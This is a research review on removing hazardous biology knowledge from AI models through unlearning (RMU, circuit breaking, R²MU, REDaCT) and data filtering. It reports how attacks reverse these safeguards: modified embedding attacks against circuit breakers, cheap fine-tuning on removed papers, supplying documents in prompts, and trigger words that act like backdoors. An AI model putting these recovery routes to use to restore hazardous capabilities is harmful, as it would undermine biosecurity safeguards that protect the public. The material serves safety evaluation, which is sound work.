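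Later analysis suggests that RMU hides much of the hazardous knowledge rather than removing it. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, RMU works mostly by adding "junk" to the model's internal activity when the subject is hazardous. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant proportion of its hazardous knowledge. Some hazardous knowledge stayed inaccessible, so RMU did more than add junk.

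### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built on RMU but aimed at harmful responses of every kind. Their method, circuit breaking, has no fixed target for the activations. It turns them away from the direction they had in the original model, until the two are at right angles. The loss on harmful text is

max(0, cos(*r₀*, *r*))

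where *r₀* stands for the original activations and *r* for the new ones. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations were just two numbers, (3, 4), then (4, −3) would bring the loss to zero, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Negative values also count as zero, so training has no reason to turn the activations further. A second loss holds the activations on ordinary text in place, as in RMU.

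Training begins with only the loss that turns the harmful activations, and by the end it gives equal weight to the loss that preserves the ordinary ones. Zou and colleagues prefer right angles to a random target because RMU's constant *c* needs extensive tuning. A model that refuses a request never produces the activations they wanted to change, so they trained on harmful responses with the requests removed.

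Across direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, Llama 3 8B complied in an average of 38.1 percent of cases before circuit breaking and 3.8 percent afterwards, and its score for general conversation barely changed. However, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to one of these attacks and succeeded every time. This attack alters the numbers that encode the prompt, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can do but an ordinary user of a closed model cannot.

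Circuit breaking depends on what the model is processing, so it could interfere with a hazardous request whether the relevant facts come from the model's weights or from text the user supplies. Data filtering is not designed to address the second case.

### Whether unlearning removes information

A model that scores poorly after unlearning may have lost the information or may only have stopped using it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test to distinguish the two.

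They start from a strict definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the date would have ended up with the same weights, apart from the effects of chance. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the correct answer, *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment:

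1. Collect facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Use unlearning on all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining facts reveal almost nothing about the test facts, so if the model answers the test questions well, the answers must have been in its weights before retraining. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

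Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget text worse while still predicting other text well. For facts learned during pretraining, including those in a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method. Even unlearning strong enough to seriously damage other abilities often left the facts recoverable.

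The recovery rate slightly overstates the result because it does not subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 52.8 percent. But a model with no knowledge of the subject would still score 25 percent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42 percent. Measured as a share of the original model's advantage over guessing, recovery would be 27.8 out of 35 points, or 79 percent. Even after this correction, most of the information was still there.

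The results differed for one set of facts, randomly generated birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught the model through fine-tuning and then unlearned. The recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three methods, which may be close to what guessing would produce, but it was still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make the changes easier to reverse. If so, a study that teaches a model invented facts and then removes them will overstate how thoroughly unlearning would remove virology learned in pretraining.

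Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) mostly used attacks that leave the model's weights unchanged, so they can reveal only knowledge that unlearning left behind. Deeb and Roger cite it among earlier evidence that unlearning methods fail against attacks that would not work if the knowledge had really been removed. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues found that training on a small amount of loosely related text, such as public medical articles, could reverse unlearning. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, add that even if tests find no trace of the removed knowledge in a model, a product built on that model may still contain it, because search indexes, saved memories and later updates can reintroduce it.

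Unlearning that only hides knowledge may be acceptable for a closed model. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. A company can make it even harder to reach by controlling access to its model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on access controls.

The test covers only facts. A skill such as coding cannot be split into independent parts, one for retraining and one for testing, because practicing either would improve both. Deeb and Roger therefore say that their test cannot evaluate the unlearning of capabilities, and that one reason they did not use the full WMDP is that it includes skill-based questions. The 88 percent figure shows how poorly unlearning removes recall, but it does not measure the effect on troubleshooting.

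### Knowledge that leaks through written reasoning

These experiments used models that answer directly. A reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought, so removed knowledge can appear there as well as in the answer. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues tested two small reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. After RMU, both scored about 31 percent on WMDP, which suggested that the unlearning had worked, but their chains of thought often still contained the removed knowledge.

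To measure this, Wang and colleagues used another model, o3-mini, to check each chain of thought for leaks. A chain counted as leaking if it added knowledge relevant to the question, ruled out a wrong option or pointed towards the right answer. This definition is broad, and some of the leaks would be of little use to anyone. After RMU, 19.7 percent of the smaller model's chains of thought and 31.2 percent of the larger model's leaked.

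Making the model skip its reasoning barely helped. The smaller model still leaked in 18.9 percent of cases when the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section, and in 19.6 percent when they penalised words that signal reflection, such as "wait".

R²MU extends RMU to the model's reasoning. It splits each hazardous text into pieces, has the model write a chain of thought about each piece, and pushes the activations on that reasoning towards the random vector. A further loss keeps the activations on worked mathematics problems close to those of the original model.

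| Percent | Reasoning that leaks | WMDP | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8-billion model, untreated** | 72.5 | 61.8 | 33.3 | 86.0 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 26.0 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| R²MU without the mathematics | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.6 |
| R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 33.3 | 84.2 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| **14-billion model, untreated** | 86.5 | 75.7 | 53.3 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 73.4 |
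| RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 68.2 |
| R²MU without the mathematics | 0.8 | 31.0 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 68.2 |
| R²MU | 0 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 91.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |

R²MU almost eliminated the leaks and kept nearly all of the reasoning ability that the three reasoning tests measure. RMU clearly harmed reasoning in the larger model. The evidence of harm is weak in the smaller model, whose AIME 2024 score fell from 33.3 to 26 percent, a difference of about two of the test's 30 problems. Both methods lowered MMLU scores by five to seven points.

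The leaks matter most when users can read the reasoning. A company can hide a closed model's reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can see all of it. The leaks also support Deeb and Roger's finding that a model can retain knowledge even when it scores poorly on tests of it. Wang and colleagues did not test R²MU against attacks or further fine-tuning. R²MU scrambles activations in the same way as RMU, so there is no strong reason to expect it to remove information more thoroughly.

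R²MU also seems to have a serious side effect. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, applied it to reasoning models and found that the models' reasoning collapsed on at least 95 percent of questions about the removed facts. The models repeated themselves or broke off, and in the published example the model never reached an answer. The good mathematics scores are compatible with this finding because they came from questions outside the forget domain. Collapsed reasoning is safer than a leak if the question is hazardous, but it would make the model useless to a student with a legitimate question in the same domain.

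REDaCT, published in October 2026, leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model is reasoning:

1. A small classifier checks the chain of thought sentence by sentence for removed knowledge.
2. At the first leak, the system deletes that sentence and everything after it.
3. It inserts a corrective embedding, a short sequence of numbers in place of words, which Maccoby and Wang trained to steer the model towards saying that it does not know.
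4. The model continues from there, and the check repeats until no leaks remain or the system reaches a set number of attempts.

Maccoby and Wang report that REDaCT removed the facts from every answer and almost every chain of thought, without collapse. But they tested it on invented biographies of fictional authors, where every fact has a clear boundary. A biosecurity version would need a classifier that can distinguish hazardous sentences from ordinary ones about the same technique. They describe REDaCT as a mitigation rather than deletion. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier, so REDaCT is closer to the output filters that companies put around closed models than to unlearning in the usual sense.

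### Facts that return through related facts

A model may also fail a direct question about a removed fact and still use the fact to answer another question. In August 2026, Qian, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. In one example, the direct question asks for a man's citizenship, which is French, and the indirect question asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. To answer the second question, the model has to combine his French citizenship with the fact that France is in Europe, which is called multi-hop reasoning.

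Earlier benchmarks mostly asked direct questions, and the few that included multi-hop questions relied on simple chains like this one. Qian and colleagues added five other structures:

- Applying a general rule to a particular case.
- Transferring a property from one name to another name for the same thing.
- Finding the one thing that meets several conditions.
- Eliminating alternatives until one is left.
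- Working backwards from a false consequence to a false premise.

They tested six unlearning methods on three models, using general facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Their measure of success, forget quality, is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

A score of 100 percent means that the model lost all of its correct answers, and a negative score means that it improved. RMU's results varied widely:

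| RMU forget quality (percent) | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.7 | 21.5 | 14.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.7 | 49.4 | 29.5 | 33.6 |

Results on one kind of question are a poor guide to results on the others, and indirect questions did not always reveal more than direct ones. Another method, which subtracts weight changes associated with the facts, scored 63.5 percent for chains on the Llama model but only 27.6 percent for working backwards. RMU was weak even on direct questions, perhaps because its designers meant it to suppress a whole subject rather than scattered facts.

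Some of the apparent leakage may be guesswork. A model with no information about which country a man came from could still guess "Europe" from his name, especially since there are few continents.

However, hidden knowledge probably accounts for much of it. Qian and colleagues also tried three recovery methods that give the model no new information, and in most cases these brought back a substantial share of the lost answers. For RMU, multi-hop answers were easier to recover than direct ones in eight of the nine combinations of model and recovery method. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly blocks the obvious route to a fact and leaves the connections around it intact.

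The leaked fact was probably still in the weights, and the indirect question gave the model another way to reach it. This differs from working out an absent fact from first principles, which critics expect future models to do. A well-filtered model has no hidden copy of the fact, so multi-hop leakage should be a greater problem for unlearning than for filtering.

None of the six methods combined good forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning. On Llama and the Wikidata facts, RMU kept 99.2 percent of the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks but made it forget little. PALU reached a forget quality of 93.0 percent but halved the reasoning score. PALU's scores for the same model are lower in the paper's main results, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

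### Reasoning skill that no method targeted

In all of these experiments, leaked knowledge counts as a failure of unlearning, and lost reasoning counts as damage. Wang and colleagues designed R²MU to preserve reasoning and treated the high mathematics scores as a success. If a misuser benefits mainly from a model's skill at diagnosis, a method could pass all of these tests and leave that skill intact. Better protection against leaks would not help, because nobody had tried to remove the skill.

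Researchers disagree about whether WMDP, the usual benchmark, covers such skill. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as a test of domain-specific facts that separates hazardous knowledge from general reasoning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) says that it probes "higher-level reasoning" rather than retrieval of a memorised association. The second paper used only the cybersecurity questions, which require more analysis of code, so both descriptions may be partly right. Newer work such as *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still uses WMDP to measure forgetting and MMLU to measure side effects, and neither score would show whether a model had become worse at working out why an experiment failed.

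The version of R²MU without the mathematics loss suggests what would happen if a developer targeted reasoning. Like RMU, it scrambles the activations on hazardous text, but it also scrambles those on the reasoning that models wrote about that text. This addition made the smaller model fail every mathematics and science problem, although RMU alone had done little harm to its reasoning. Reasoning about biology and reasoning about mathematics evidently share many of the same mechanisms. Adding the mathematics problems to training repaired the damage and kept the hazardous reasoning suppressed, so the two kinds of reasoning can be separated to some extent when the subjects are far apart.

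Hazardous and ordinary laboratory work can use the same equipment and fail for the same reasons. If a student and a misuser ask a model the same question about a failed experiment, it will help both equally. Unlearning can therefore selectively block only questions whose content reveals the hazard, because blocking a question phrased in general terms would deny everyone the same help.

Current unlearning methods are imprecise even where it is possible to separate harmful from harmless knowledge. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set in a harmless question can make a model treated with RMU or a similar method misbehave. A vaccine researcher could hardly describe a problem without such words. The paper compares them to backdoor triggers, which activate hidden behaviour that an attacker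 has planted in a model, and proposes adding random noise during training to reduce their effect.

Other researchers use a feature-selective method, criticising RMU for disturbing activations regardless of what they represent. This problem matters most where hazardous and useful knowledge overlap. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes suppressing individual features that respond to hazardous biology but rarely to ordinary biology, and reports that this keeps more safe knowledge than RMU. The approach is promising for removing facts, but a feature for "compare the possible causes of a failure" would presumably respond to both kinds of biology, so this method would not suppress it.

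Even a fairly precise unlearning method would affect many honest users, because misuse is rare. In an invented example, if one in 10,000 troubleshooting questions were hazardous, and unlearning blocked 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest, then out of a million questions it would block 90 hazardous ones and about 20,000 ordinary ones. A developer might accept this tradeoff if the hazard were serious enough, especially if blocked researchers could apply to use an untreated model. A developer that releases open weights would have to keep the untreated version private.

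Some hazardous troubleshooting depends on obscure facts about a particular agent or method, and unlearning those facts should weaken a model's ability to do it without much harm to general laboratory help. For other hazardous troubleshooting, a developer could copy the approach that preserved mathematical ability in R²MU and include worked examples of ordinary laboratory troubleshooting in the retain set. But Li and colleagues found that models relearned the removed knowledge when the retain text was too similar to the forget text. The examples that would best protect ordinary laboratory help may therefore also be the most likely to restore hazardous help.

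## Restoring removed knowledge through fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the subject its developer tried to remove. Unlearning probably leaves most of the facts in the weights, so further training only has to make them usable again, and even someone who lacks the facts may be able to do this. If the facts were instead filtered out of the training data, they were never in the weights, and an attacker who lacks them has to find documents containing them first.

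To measure recovery, researchers fine-tune the treated model until it matches an untreated one, or until they reach the limit of their experiment. The cost has two main parts:

recovery cost = computing + suitable text

Most published prices cover only the computing.

### Resistance to 10,000 steps of training

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on papers from the WMDP-Bio collection for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 305 million tokens. After this training, the models still scored below the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, so filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning.

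The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change. Deeb and Roger had similarly found that, with other unlearning methods, retraining a model on some facts brought back unrelated ones. Fine-tuning an unlearned model can reveal facts the attacker never had, while a filtered model mostly learns what the attacker gives it. For an attacker who lacks only facts, this difference matters more than the number of fine-tuning steps.

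The attack was unusually well matched to the test because its text came from the same collection of papers as the filter and the test questions. A real attacker would rarely have such a dataset. However, the researchers warn that other attacks might recover more of the removed knowledge than theirs did.

The models had not been trained to reason, so the experiment measured how slowly facts return, not whether a model could use them to troubleshoot. Each restored fact adds more uplift if the model is already good at troubleshooting. For example, if uplift is modeled as facts multiplied by skill, fine-tuning that raises the available facts from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the chance of success by 0.18 when skill is 0.6, and by 0.27 when skill is 0.9. A more capable model might also learn the facts from less text, although *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's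 fine-tuning test of gpt-oss, suggests that extra biology training may not bring quick gains.

### Cheap computing and scarce text

The attack that the filtered models withstood was cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Aaron Maiwald and colleagues, estimates that one full run took close to 10 hours on a single H200, a chip used for training AI models. That is about $50 at $5 an hour, and the paper estimates that reversing the filter costs less than $100.

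A standard rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token of training, gives a similar figure. With 6.86 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, the run needs

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

At the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their own experiments, one chip would need about 10 hours, which would cost about $52.

After the fine-tuning run, the filtered model still performed worse than the unfiltered one, so the run did not fully reverse the filtering. Full recovery would take longer, but that gives developers little protection, since ten times as much training would still cost only about $500.

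O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that computing power is a weak barrier, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run many more. They expect suitable text to be scarcer. Because WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop, they suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. A collection of truly hazardous material might be even harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that their estimate assumes a suitable dataset is available.

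The argument is plausible, but the $200,000 figure only weakly supports it. Much of that money presumably paid for specialists to write and check the questions, which an attacker would not need. The papers in the collection already existed, and gathering them costs much less than writing an exam about them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort spent on a dataset affects the success of fine-tuning. As a precaution, they did not release the documents their filter had removed.

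If text is the scarce input, developers should judge a safeguard more by how much text an attacker needs to undo it than by how much computing. Suppose the text costs $20,000 and the computing $50. A safeguard that makes the computing ten times as expensive raises the total by about 2 percent, while one that doubles the amount of text needed could nearly double the total.

Scarcity of text is a serious obstacle for someone who lacks only facts and doesn't know which documents contain them. It matters much less to a novice who has the right papers but cannot apply them, because those papers can serve as the training data. If the model already has the necessary skill, the novice may be able to give it the papers instead of fine-tuning it. The hardest knowledge to restore is probably the practical knowledge that troubleshooting tests measure, since people have written little of it down.

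### Medicine as a test case

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares filtering and unlearning directly. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each one predicted new medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, needed

- 1.5 times fewer tokens than the model with document filtering,
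- 3 times fewer than the model with loss masking, and
- 13 times fewer than the model with token removal.

The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. RMU's resistance also declined faster than filtering's as model size increased.

Document filtering has a surprisingly small advantage in Rathi and Radford's study, given that O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as post-training methods. The two studies used different unlearning methods, subjects and measures of recovery. Rathi and Radford's document filter also probably left some medicine in the training data, because medical passages can appear in documents that are mostly about something else. Token removal can take out such passages on their own, and it was nearly nine times as resistant as document filtering (13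 / 1.5).

For an attacker who lacks only facts, the 13-fold ratio may understate the benefit of filtering. It compares how much medical text each model needed, but fine-tuning may restore an unlearned model's facts even when the text doesn't contain them. If the model already has the reasoning skill, neither safeguard removes it, and the ratio measures only how quickly an attacker can restore the facts that skill needs.

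Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer could do more than leave the text out. They filtered medical documents from the pretraining data, then used some of the removed documents to train the model against medicine. Pretraining alternated between two kinds of step, which in simplified form are

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇*L*(retained text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη* ∇*L*(removed text)

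Here *θ* is the model's weights, *L* the prediction loss, *η* the step size and *c* the strength of the suppression. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary steps make the model better at predicting retained text, while suppression steps, which were much rarer, make it worse at predicting medical text.

Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model. They applied RMU to a model already trained on document-filtered data, so their RMU results are not directly comparable with Rathi and Radford's.

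| Medical tokens needed (millions) | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the removed knowledge about 20-fold over filtering alone. RMU raised it by less than half, even though it used the same number of medical tokens. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, but the exact trend is uncertain because Glarou and Jaggi changed the suppression strength for the largest model and pretrained each model only once.

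The suppressed model kept most of its other abilities. At the largest size, its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Its loss on medical questions was 4.09 higher, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone, and its loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Starting suppression later in pretraining made the removed knowledge harder to restore but usually did more damage to biology performance.

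Even so, 2.09 million tokens is very little text. If a long scientific paper contains 10,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 200 papers to restore the suppressed model and 10 to restore the filtered one. On these figures, good text would have to be extremely rare to keep an attacker from finding enough for either model.

However, the test probably makes recovery look easier than it is. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned and tested the models on the same kind of medical paper, while the unfiltered model they had to match had learned from educational web pages. The fine-tuned models probably gained some of their advantage by learning the style of medical papers. When the researchers continued the attack well beyond recovery, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, though by then it did no worse than the one with token filtering.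 A model can therefore regain its ability to predict medical text before it regains the ability to answer medical questions.

With suppression, an attacker who lacks only facts has to find more text for fine-tuning, unless reusing the same papers works just as well. Suppression probably leaves most of the model's existing general reasoning skill intact, as the small change on general text suggests, but it could do more harm to skills close to the forget domain. When the classifier wrongly marks a useful document as hazardous, filtering only withholds that document, while suppression may also train the model against it. For a biosecurity filter, such documents could include ordinary laboratory troubleshooting.

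### Models of proteins and genomes

Biological sequence models, by contrast, do no verbal reasoning. A protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Researchers can use its predictions to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein.

Maiwald and colleagues pretrained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a full set of sequences and on sets without viral proteins. Removing all viral proteins raised the loss on them by 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest. Loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. As in the experiments on language models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened because the unfiltered models improved faster with size.

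Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the 3-billion-parameter model, matching the unfiltered model's predictions of viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 chip, or about $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. The ability to predict the effects of mutations recovered sooner, for about $16 to $23. The restored models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

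Data scarcity offers little protection here. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding sequences from their estimate because most are already public. They suggest that developers may need to control access to the models, or that holders of sensitive data may need to control access to the data.

Their results also help separate the effect of general protein knowledge from that of viral data. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 60 percent), and 99 percent as much on non-viral mutations. General knowledge of proteins therefore provided perhaps a third of the improvement on viruses, and the rest required viral data.

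In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model to predict mutations in non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral proteins. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed clearly ahead. This implies that an attacker who lacks only data can make up for some of it by training a model on harmless examples. The missing data still helps a model that already has the skill. A language model may be better at filling such gaps because it can reason about them in words.

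*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) studied Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. The researchers built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses. They held others back to see whether the model could generalise to them.

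When the fine-tuning data excluded one species but included its close relatives, the model learned in 0.72 hours on an H100 to predict the excluded species' genetic sequences about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. When the data excluded a whole genus, much longer training brought only a modest improvement in one case and no significant improvement in the other.

Data on close relatives can therefore replace data on a missing species, but data on more distant relatives is a poor substitute for data on a missing genus. An attacker who lacks only certain data may not need the exact data the developer removed, so a filter for a single species would be easy to get around. The model's existing general skill helped only with material close to its training data, which fits the view that a model can work out a missing fact when it knows something very similar and struggles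 when it does not.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts the effects of mutations on viruses. They correlated the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning for 28.9 hours raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without a filter.

They obtained a similar result without changing Evo 2 by using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity, which reached a correlation of 0.159. They conclude that the filtered model already contained relevant knowledge. This is only partly convincing, because the best probe of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, reached about 0.10. Much of the probe's success may therefore have come from the examples used to fit it. Evo 2 had a larger advantage over Llama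 when the probe predicted virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes), but that test covered only one type of virus.

Wei, Siegel and Henderson caution in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account of the work, that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse. The work also had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so it is unclear how much ability the filter removed or how much of it fine-tuning restored. The protein study is better evidence about recovery because it includes an unfiltered model for comparison.

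### Recovery costs in larger models

The studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are easier to restore. Rathi and Radford found that the amount of fine-tuning needed, as a share of pretraining, falls as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that it rises. The share is

share = tokens needed for recovery / tokens used in pretraining

and much of the disagreement comes from the bottom of this fraction. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, in proportion to their size. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens.

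The number of tokens needed for recovery can rise with model size even as it falls as a share of pretraining tokens. This happened with suppression in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, which increased pretraining from about 2.3 billion tokens for the smallest model to about 20.6 billion for the largest. Recovery needed five times as many tokens in the largest model as in the smallest, but the share fell from 0.017 to 0.010 percent. With document filtering, the number of tokens barely changed, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, while the share fell from about 0.006 percent to 0.0005 percent.

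In the protein study, the share rose because larger models generally needed more tokens to recover. The two smallest models recovered within 0.13 billion tokens, while the 650-million-parameter model needed about a billion. The largest needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion, so it is unclear whether the number was still rising at that size. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less data. Larger models learned faster from each step, but they also had more to regain. In the medical experiments with document filtering, these effects seem to have roughly offset each other.

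An attacker's cost depends on the absolute amount of training, whatever fraction of pretraining that is. The table compares these costs at $5 an hour for the first row and $4 for the others. The two medical rows are rough calculations that assume six operations per parameter per token and the same chip efficiency as in the protein study. They exclude the time needed to set up a run.

| Model and safeguard | Outcome of fine-tuning | Time on one chip | Computing cost |
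|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9-billion language model, filtered (O'Brien and colleagues) | Still below the unfiltered model | about 10 hours | about $50 |
| 1.03-billion language model, filtered (Glarou and Jaggi) | Matched the unfiltered model on medical text | 2 seconds | less than 1 cent |
| The same, with suppression | Matched the unfiltered model on medical text | 40 seconds | about 4 cents |
| 3-billion protein model, filtered (Maiwald and colleagues) | Matched the unfiltered model on viral proteins | 12 to 20 hours | $47 to $79 |
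| 7-billion Evo 2, filtered (Wei and colleagues) | Predicted a held-back species as well as harmless DNA | 0.72 hours | about $3 |
| The same | Mutation correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 | 28.9 hours | about $116 |

The prices vary so widely mainly because the studies used models of different sizes and set different standards for success. Matching another model's predictions of medical text is a much lower standard than regaining the ability to answer expert questions. None of the studies tested whether fine-tuning restores the ability to diagnose a failed experiment.

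All of these models are small compared with the most capable open-weight models. The cost of fine-tuning on each token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters used to process it. If a model 100 times the size of the one that O'Brien and colleagues tested needed the same amount of text, a similar attack would require about $5,000 of computing. That would deter some individuals but not a well-funded group, and it would be a tiny fraction of what the developer had spent on pretraining. The attack would also take more engineering skill, because a model of that size has to be spread across many chips. The cost of the text would stay the same unless larger models needed more of it, as the protein models did up to 650 million parameters.

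## Restoring removed knowledge through retrieval and inference

Fine-tuning puts removed facts back into a model's weights, but a user may not need them there. Someone who has the right document can paste it into the prompt, and a model with a search tool may be able to retrieve the document on its own. A capable enough model might also infer a fact it has never read by combining hints from other documents.

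### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested the easiest form of retrieval, in which the model already has the right text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of hazardous-topic papers in the WMDP-Bio collection. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without seeing the paper and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract included.

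Picking the longest answer is a shortcut that weakens WMDP-Bio, so Claude was instructed not to make the correct answer the longest. It was also instructed not to mention the paper, so that each question would make sense closed-book.

The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version. When given the abstract, they scored much higher, almost matching the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model does best when it can combine what it knows with what it reads, which would explain the remaining gap.

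It is unclear how much understanding the open-book questions required. The paper describes them as trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, but the instructions for writing them called for PhD-level questions that would need deep understanding and solid background knowledge even in an open-book exam. Trivial questions would only involve matching a phrase in the abstract to one of the options, whereas answering harder ones would mean the models had kept enough general biology to interpret an unfamiliar result. Most of the questions were probably closer to trivial, since the models were small and had mediocre scores on general exams.

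The test is good evidence that a filtered model can read hazardous material and use it to answer a question. It does not show that the model could have found the material, judged whether it was reliable or helped someone apply it in a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book condition to a search system that always returns the right passage, with nothing misleading or contradictory. Real searches are less reliable. If *r* is the chance that a search finds the right passage, and a failed search leaves the model no worse off than before, then

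accuracy with search = *r* × open-book accuracy + (1 − *r*) × closed-book accuracy

The table applies this formula to invented scores. The unfiltered model gets 60 percent closed-book and 90 percent open-book, and the filtered model gets 25 and 85 percent.

| Chance that the search succeeds (percent) | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| 50 | 75 | 55 | 20 |
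| 90 | 87 | 79 | 8 |
| 100 | 90 | 85 | 5 |

Under these assumptions, filtering matters mostly when the search fails. It would do little to withhold facts found in well-known papers, but more to withhold a practical detail from an obscure document in the unfiltered model's training data.

The table also assumes that both models search equally well, but a model that has never encountered a field may lack the right search terms. It can make up for this by searching repeatedly, provided it can identify the right passage. Five independent searches, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would find the passage at least once about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

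### Adding circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, which disrupts the processing of hazardous text, to their filtered models. This made the models less likely to answer the biology questions correctly, even when the prompt contained the answer. A variant that also trained the model against deliberate disturbances of its internal activity had the same effect.

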